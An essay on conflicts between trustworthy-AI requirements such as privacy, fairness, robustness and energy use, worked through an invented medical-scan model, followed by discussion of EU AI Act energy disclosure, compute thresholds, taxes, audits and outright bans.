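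The paper's evidence only partly supports its conclusion that weaker privacy makes results fairer. When pictures of clothing were divided evenly among participants, weakening privacy by raising ε from 2 to 8 reduced the variance of the loss between participants from 0.0064 to 0.0022 for one algorithm. But when handwritten digits were divided unevenly, the variance rose from 0.015 to 0.073, although the paper describes this as a fall. Perhaps the heavy noise used for stronger privacy had made the model about equally bad for everyone. A requirement for equal results therefore also needs a minimum standard of performance.

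Wasif and colleagues also tested encryption, which lets a server combine the hospitals' updates without reading them. One type, homomorphic encryption, kept fairness measures within 5% of the baseline but took two to three times as much computing. Encryption protects only the updates, so the finished model can still reveal its training data. In one test on unevenly divided brain scans, the score for detecting training records was 0.94 with homomorphic encryption and 0.71 with noise added by each hospital. The paper's formula for this score cannot give values above 0.5, so only their ranking is very informative. The scan company sends its model to every customer, so encryption could not replace differential privacy.

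Ramesh and colleagues found in 2026 that private training also conflicts with truthfulness in language models. Some of this conflict may depend on the training method. *DP-SelFT* (2026) fine-tunes only selected parts of a language model and reports consistently better results than existing methods under the same privacy guarantees. One likely reason is that private training adds noise to every parameter it updates. Updating a hundredth as many parameters makes the noise a tenth as large overall, while the limit on each example's gradient stays the same.

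### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Some conflicts follow from arithmetic. Suppose the company wants its model to treat patients at two hospitals equally in three ways: the same share of alarms should be correct, the same share of diseased patients should be missed, and the same share of healthy patients should get a false alarm. If p is the share of patients with the disease, v the share of alarms that are correct, and m the share of diseased patients missed, then

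$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If 80% of flagged patients have the disease and the model misses 5% of cases at both hospitals, the false-alarm rate is 2.6% where 10% of patients have the disease and 10.2% where 30% do. No algorithm can make all three measures equal across the hospitals unless the disease rates are equal, the model never raises a false alarm, or it misses every case. *Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes competing definitions of fairness as incompatible under realistic assumptions. A requirement that allowed small differences might still be achievable if the disease rates were close.

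Privacy and accuracy on rare cases also conflict by definition. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), one training example can raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so

$$\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{trained with the example}]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{trained without it}]$$

Suppose a model trained without any examples of an unusual tumour would recognise it 10% of the time. With ε = 1, adding one example can raise this to at most 27%, whatever the algorithm or model size. The same limit applies to each further example, and to the probability of a wrong answer as well as a right one, so three examples from different patients can raise the recognition rate to at most about 90%. The conflict is therefore severe only for the rarest cases, and it shrinks if other data already help the model recognise the tumour.

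Nobody has shown that most of the other conflicts are unavoidable. Adversarial training reveals less about which examples were in the training set when that set is larger, and private training can make a model harder to fool under some settings, as Duddu and colleagues report. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes private chest X-ray models that were not systematically worse than ordinary ones, and finds that more accurate private models can reduce the disadvantages for subgroups. Stanford HAI found no shared framework for measuring trade-offs, so it is hard to tell how fast methods are improving.

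### When requirements help each other

A smaller model generally uses less energy, memorises less and is easier to interpret. Private training reduces several kinds of leak at once, because an outsider who can't tell whether a record was in the data will also find it harder to reconstruct that record. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports that robust models tend to be easier to interpret. But Duddu and colleagues note that the more readable gradients of adversarially trained models also make it easier for an attacker to reconstruct training data.

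Two defences that each work well alone can fail together. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) examines a simple rule that two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). A company might plant secret examples in its training data to recognise stolen copies of its model later. Adversarial training acts at a later stage, so the two defences are compatible under the rule, but adversarial training weakens the model's response to the planted examples.

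The Def\Con method checks whether the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or overrides the earlier one's changes. It scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones, while the simple rule scored 40% and 36%. These scores give equal weight to combinations that work and those that fail, so guessing would score 50%. Def\Con is useful for ruling out bad combinations before training them, but it does not show how much energy a good one would use.

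### Choosing a model for the hospitals

The company now has five candidates. Models A and B are the large network and the scoring rule from before, and the others are versions of A. The figures are again invented.

| Model | Accuracy at the five hospitals | Training electricity | How often an outsider correctly guesses membership | Accuracy at a sixth hospital | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
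| A: large network | 94% | 900 kWh | 68% | 74% | 45% |
| B: scoring rule | 94% | 15 kWh | 53% | 86% | 20% |
| C: A with data augmentation | 95% | 900 kWh | 68% | 83% | 50% |
| D: A with private training | 89% | 1,800 kWh | 52% | 75% | 35% |
| E: A with adversarial training | 87% | 8,100 kWh | 75% | 78% | 70% |

Model C is at least as good as A on every measure, so A is not on the Pareto frontier. The other four models are. D stays on it partly because outsiders guess correctly 52% of the time with D and 53% with B, a difference no patient would notice. As a company adds measures, it becomes easier for a model to be best at something, so the frontier helps less with choosing between models.

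The limits then decide which model the company can sell:

| Most electricity | Most correct guesses | Least accuracy at a sixth hospital | Least accuracy under attack | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kWh | 55% | 80% | No limit | B |
| 500 kWh | 55% | 80% | 40% | None |
| 1,000 kWh | 70% | 80% | 40% | C |
| 2,000 kWh | 55% | 75% | 30% | D |
| 10,000 kWh | 80% | 75% | 60% | E |

If no model passes, the company could relax a limit, look for a better algorithm or change the surrounding system. For example, it could sell Model B only to hospitals whose scanners digitally sign their images, which would stop most outside attackers without retraining. The company would have to rewrite the security requirement to apply to the whole system, and the hospitals should check that the new wording still covers the attacks they worry about.

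### Who should set the limits?

Official guidance leaves much of this open. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) compares advice from a European Commission expert group, the OECD and the US standards agency NIST. All three accept that the importance of each property depends on context and that trade-offs may be necessary. The scan company still has to choose between Models B and C.

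The company knows best what is achievable, but it gains from loose limits on harms to other people. Hospitals are better placed to set limits on missed diseases and false alarms, because they see the consequences of both. They have less reason to limit emissions or to protect people whose scans came from another hospital, so public rules should probably set those limits. Patients should also have a say in the privacy limit, although their interests differ. A strict limit protects the people in the training data but may give future patients worse diagnoses.

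A majority vote among the hospitals would not be enough. The four large ones might accept a privacy method that barely affects how well the model works for them but makes it much worse at the small one. A minimum standard for the worst-served hospital would prevent this.

If all the measures are combined into one score, somebody still has to choose the weights, and high accuracy could make up for a serious privacy leak. Setting a separate limit for each measure at least makes it clear which failure people have agreed to accept. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, 2024) compares how existing schemes combine different risks.

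Whoever sets the limits needs to know which ones models can meet. Wasif and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1 on their score for detecting training records, but the lowest score in their tables is 0.15. A hospital that copied this limit might have to reject every model. The company should therefore show its customers and the regulator the results for all its candidates, including those it would rather not sell. Otherwise it could claim that a strict limit was impossible to meet when it had only tried one kind of model.

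## Do design requirements reduce harm once systems are in use?

Even if the scan company sells a model that meets every limit the hospitals, patients and a regulator have agreed on, patients may be no better off. Most of the studies described so far tested models on existing data, and very few counted harm to people before and after a requirement took effect.

### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that computer scientists go wrong when they treat a social problem as a property of software. They were writing about fairness, but their five traps apply to other requirements too:

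- Framing: designers draw the boundary of the system too tightly. A risk score may treat defendants equally, but judges decide whom to detain, and they may follow the score for some defendants and override it for others.
- Portability: people reuse a solution where it doesn't fit. A limit of 5% missed diseases might suit yearly screening for a slow-growing disease, but be far too loose in an emergency department.
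- Formalism: a formula replaces a concept that also depends on reasons and procedure. An employer could dismiss men and women at equal rates and still dismiss one woman unfairly.
- Ripple effect: people change their behaviour when the system arrives. Radiologists who expect the model to catch the easy cases may look less carefully.
- Solutionism: the best remedy may not involve technology. If patients get late diagnoses because a hospital has no evening appointments, a better scan model will not help much.

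The best argument for stated measures is that people can inspect and contest them. An instruction to "use good judgement" gives a patients' group nothing specific to challenge. If the company writes down 5%, the group can object that the number is too high or that nobody tested it in emergency departments. A hospital can also measure its doctors' final decisions instead of the model's outputs, and keep counting missed diseases after installation to detect ripple effects.

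The reply is much weaker against solutionism, because anyone who sets a requirement for a scan model has already accepted that there will be one. The reply also works only if outsiders can see the measure and have some power to change it.

### Gaming a measure

Once a number has consequences, developers have a reason to improve it in the cheapest way, even if the harm stays the same. Compute accounting, which means adding up the calculations used to build a model, gives them plenty of room. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. There are two common ways to estimate the total:

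$$C\approx 6ND\qquad\qquad C\approx G\cdot t\cdot F\cdot u$$

In the first, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the second, G is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, F is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed it achieves.

A developer that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Suppose a trillion-parameter model generated two trillion of those tokens. Generating them took about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴. If those operations count, the total is 1.36 × 10²⁵ and the developer is over the threshold.

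The other formula is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 30 days, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation and 0.91 × 10²⁵ at 35%. A developer who is allowed to choose the utilisation rate can therefore decide whether the total exceeds 10²⁵.

Some loopholes in computing thresholds are easy to close. For example, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. But counting more types of computing can discourage precautions. Adversarial training can require nine times as much computing, so a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to skip it.

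A measure can also reward the wrong thing when nobody is cheating. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, describe power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. German law caps this ratio at 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the centre's age. Suppose a centre uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for cooling and other overheads, giving a ratio of 1.2. More efficient chips then cut computing to 50 units and overheads to 15. The centre now uses 46% less energy, but its ratio has risen to 1.3 and it may break the law. A regulator that also looked at total energy would see the improvement.

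### An energy duty becomes law

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, they may base the figure on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

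It is unclear which energy use the Act covers. Ebert and colleagues concluded that it leaves out inference, often the larger part of a model's energy use, and proposed an interpretation that would include it.

A voluntary code of practice, drawn up by companies, academics and civil society groups, helps providers comply with the Act. If a provider lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier, the code's documentation form lets it state what is missing instead of giving an energy figure. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that this exemption violates the Act and makes the duty to disclose energy use unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

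The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to justify that position and to address the complaint about energy. The inquiry began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

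The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the inquiry by urging the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims for energy consumption data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, published 8 October 2026). The Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders, so this did not in itself remove the exemption.

Meanwhile, the Commission was still working out how to measure the energy. It ran a consultation from 10 April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that it covered both training and inference, and asked whether companies could get the data they needed. The answers would also inform the design of a possible energy and emissions label. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency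 labeling system* notes that the Commission has no legal basis for such a label under the AI Act, so a compulsory one would presumably need new legislation.

The EU's enforcement powers are further along than its standards for measuring energy use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the Bundesnetzagentur notes that the standards on energy efficiency have not been delivered, so detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. Two providers could honestly report very different energy figures for the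 same work, much as Google's measurements of one prompt ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 Wh.

The rules for data centres have had similar problems. Centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy and water use each year, but Ebert and colleagues note that the Commission publishes its sustainability indicators only in aggregate. In a legal complaint, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports alleges that EU rules keep the figures for individual centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*). A dispute over nuclear power has also delayed a sustainability label, apparently for data centres (Stan, 2026, *EU tells Big Tech*). Germany went further than the EU by setting targets for efficiency and renewable energy, but its government now wants to relax the rules for data centres considerably (Oder, 2026, *Anhörung zum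 Energieeffizienzgesetz*).

None of this shows that the AI Act has reduced energy use, and there is little reason to expect much from a confidential figure with no limit on consumption. Collecting the figure could still be a useful first step, since regulators need data to set a sensible limit.

### Logs, accuracy and security

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a patient learned after a year that a scan had missed a tumour, the logs would be available only if the scan company had kept them longer than the minimum.

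Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and take suitable measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and altered inputs. The Act gives no minimum figures. That is reasonable for a law that covers such different systems, but it leaves others to make the hardest decision, which is what level counts as appropriate.

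Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the detail. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard can presume that they comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was a major reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Amendments in 2026 led to this timetable:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of new general-purpose models, including energy | 2 August 2025 |
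| Commission's power to fine providers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The scan company therefore has until August 2028 to comply with Articles 12 and 15, although medical-device law already applies to it. Nobody can yet know whether these articles protect patients.

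The people who write the standards decide much of what the law requires, because they choose the measure. Large companies can usually afford to send more experts to standards committees than patients' groups can. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked for more openness about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

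### Taxes and purchasing rules

A tax on each unit of harm leaves the design to the developer, who then has a reason to make every reduction in harm that costs less than the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives two other purposes for a tax, compensating the people harmed and funding regulators. Governments already have staff who collect taxes and audit companies.

Companies change different things depending on what the government taxes. A tax on electricity use rewards efficient models, while a charge on reserved capacity rewards accurate forecasts of demand. Ohio has something like a capacity charge. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Under a special tariff, large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, so one that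 reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's list of data-centre requests shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This is good evidence that charges change companies' plans, but weak evidence that they save energy, because many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative. Virginia has since approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

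The main objection to a tax is that it requires measuring the harm and setting a reasonable price for it. Electricity use can be metered, but it's hard to separate AI's share from that of a data centre's other work, and companies may move to places with lower taxes. Paying a tax also wouldn't undo a harm such as a leak of hospital records. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers privacy loss and discrimination possibly unsuitable for taxation altogether, because they violate people's rights.

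Buyers can instead refuse to purchase systems that miss their limits. If a national health service did this, the scan company would lose a large customer by ignoring the sixth hospital. Evidence from construction suggests that one buyer's requirements can also influence other buyers and suppliers. In *Government green procurement spillovers* (2014), Simcoe and Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities also adopted the standard more often, and local suppliers invested in expertise in it.

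Software may not work the same way, and the buyer needs enough expertise to check the seller's claims. Purchasing rules also mainly protect the people the buyer cares about, so hospitals' rules would probably do little to reduce emissions.

### Disclosure and teaching

Disclosure works if customers, journalists or regulators react to what they learn. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2018 outside audit of commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found that their systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered,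 had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison because nobody had tested them at the start, but it is unlikely that all three named companies improved this much for unrelated reasons. The audit published comparable results under each company's name, unlike the AI Act's confidential energy figures. The main objection is that a better test result may not mean less harm. More accurate face analysis could also make unwanted surveillance more effective.

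Teaching might change what designers think to measure. In a typical algorithms exercise, students submit a model and are graded on its accuracy. A lecturer could also ask them to report its training energy, its accuracy on the worst-served group and the result of a membership inference test, and to defend their choice between two models on the Pareto frontier. This would teach students to treat these harms as part of the technical problem rather than a topic for a separate ethics lecture.

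There is little evidence that teaching changes behaviour. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 ethical dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider the ACM's code had no observed effect on their answers. A reminder is much weaker than a term of practice, so this doesn't show that courses fail. But even well-trained graduates usually work towards targets their managers set, and a manager who rewards only accuracy can undo much of that training.

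### Do requirements slow down useful systems?

Delaying a system to test it can also harm people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scan company's model would find 200 diseases a year that doctors miss, and that testing it at new hospitals takes six months. About 100 patients would go undiagnosed because of the delay. If there is a 10% chance that testing reveals a fault that would have caused 500 missed diagnoses, testing prevents 50 missed diagnoses on average, so the delay does more harm than good. At a 30% chance, testing prevents 150 on average and does more good than harm. The company could avoid much of this tradeoff by using the model at the five hospitals it knows while testing it elsewhere.

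There is evidence that broad rules can stop useful products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that consumers' benefits from apps would fall by about a third in the long run. The estimate leaves out the value of the privacy people gained, so it can't show that the law did more harm than good. It is still a serious warning, because people can't see which apps developers decided not to make.

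This is a strong argument against applying every requirement to every system, but a weaker one against a few limits on systems that can seriously injure people, particularly when the test takes days rather than months. Fixed costs such as audits and paperwork also burden small companies most, and may protect large ones from competition.

### Systems that nobody should build

Other critics think design requirements permit too much. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire about a company that uses an algorithm to choose which elderly people to turn into food. An audit finds that the algorithm treats some groups unfairly, so the company corrects the bias, explains its decisions and sets up an appeals process. The system still kills people after these changes, even though it now meets common standards of fairness, accountability and transparency.

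Some lawmakers have accepted that better design cannot make every use of AI acceptable. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses regardless of how accurate the system is. These include some kinds of social scoring, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.

Bans have problems too. Lawmakers have to define the forbidden use precisely, and their definition may prohibit valuable uses or leave an obvious loophole. People also disagree about which uses are unacceptable, and a ban prevents anyone from learning from a careful trial.

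It helps to imagine that the system never makes a mistake. If the scan company's model were always right, patients would benefit, so limits on its errors address most of the danger to them. But if a government used a perfect face-recognition system to find everyone who had attended a protest, the protesters would be in more danger than with a faulty one.
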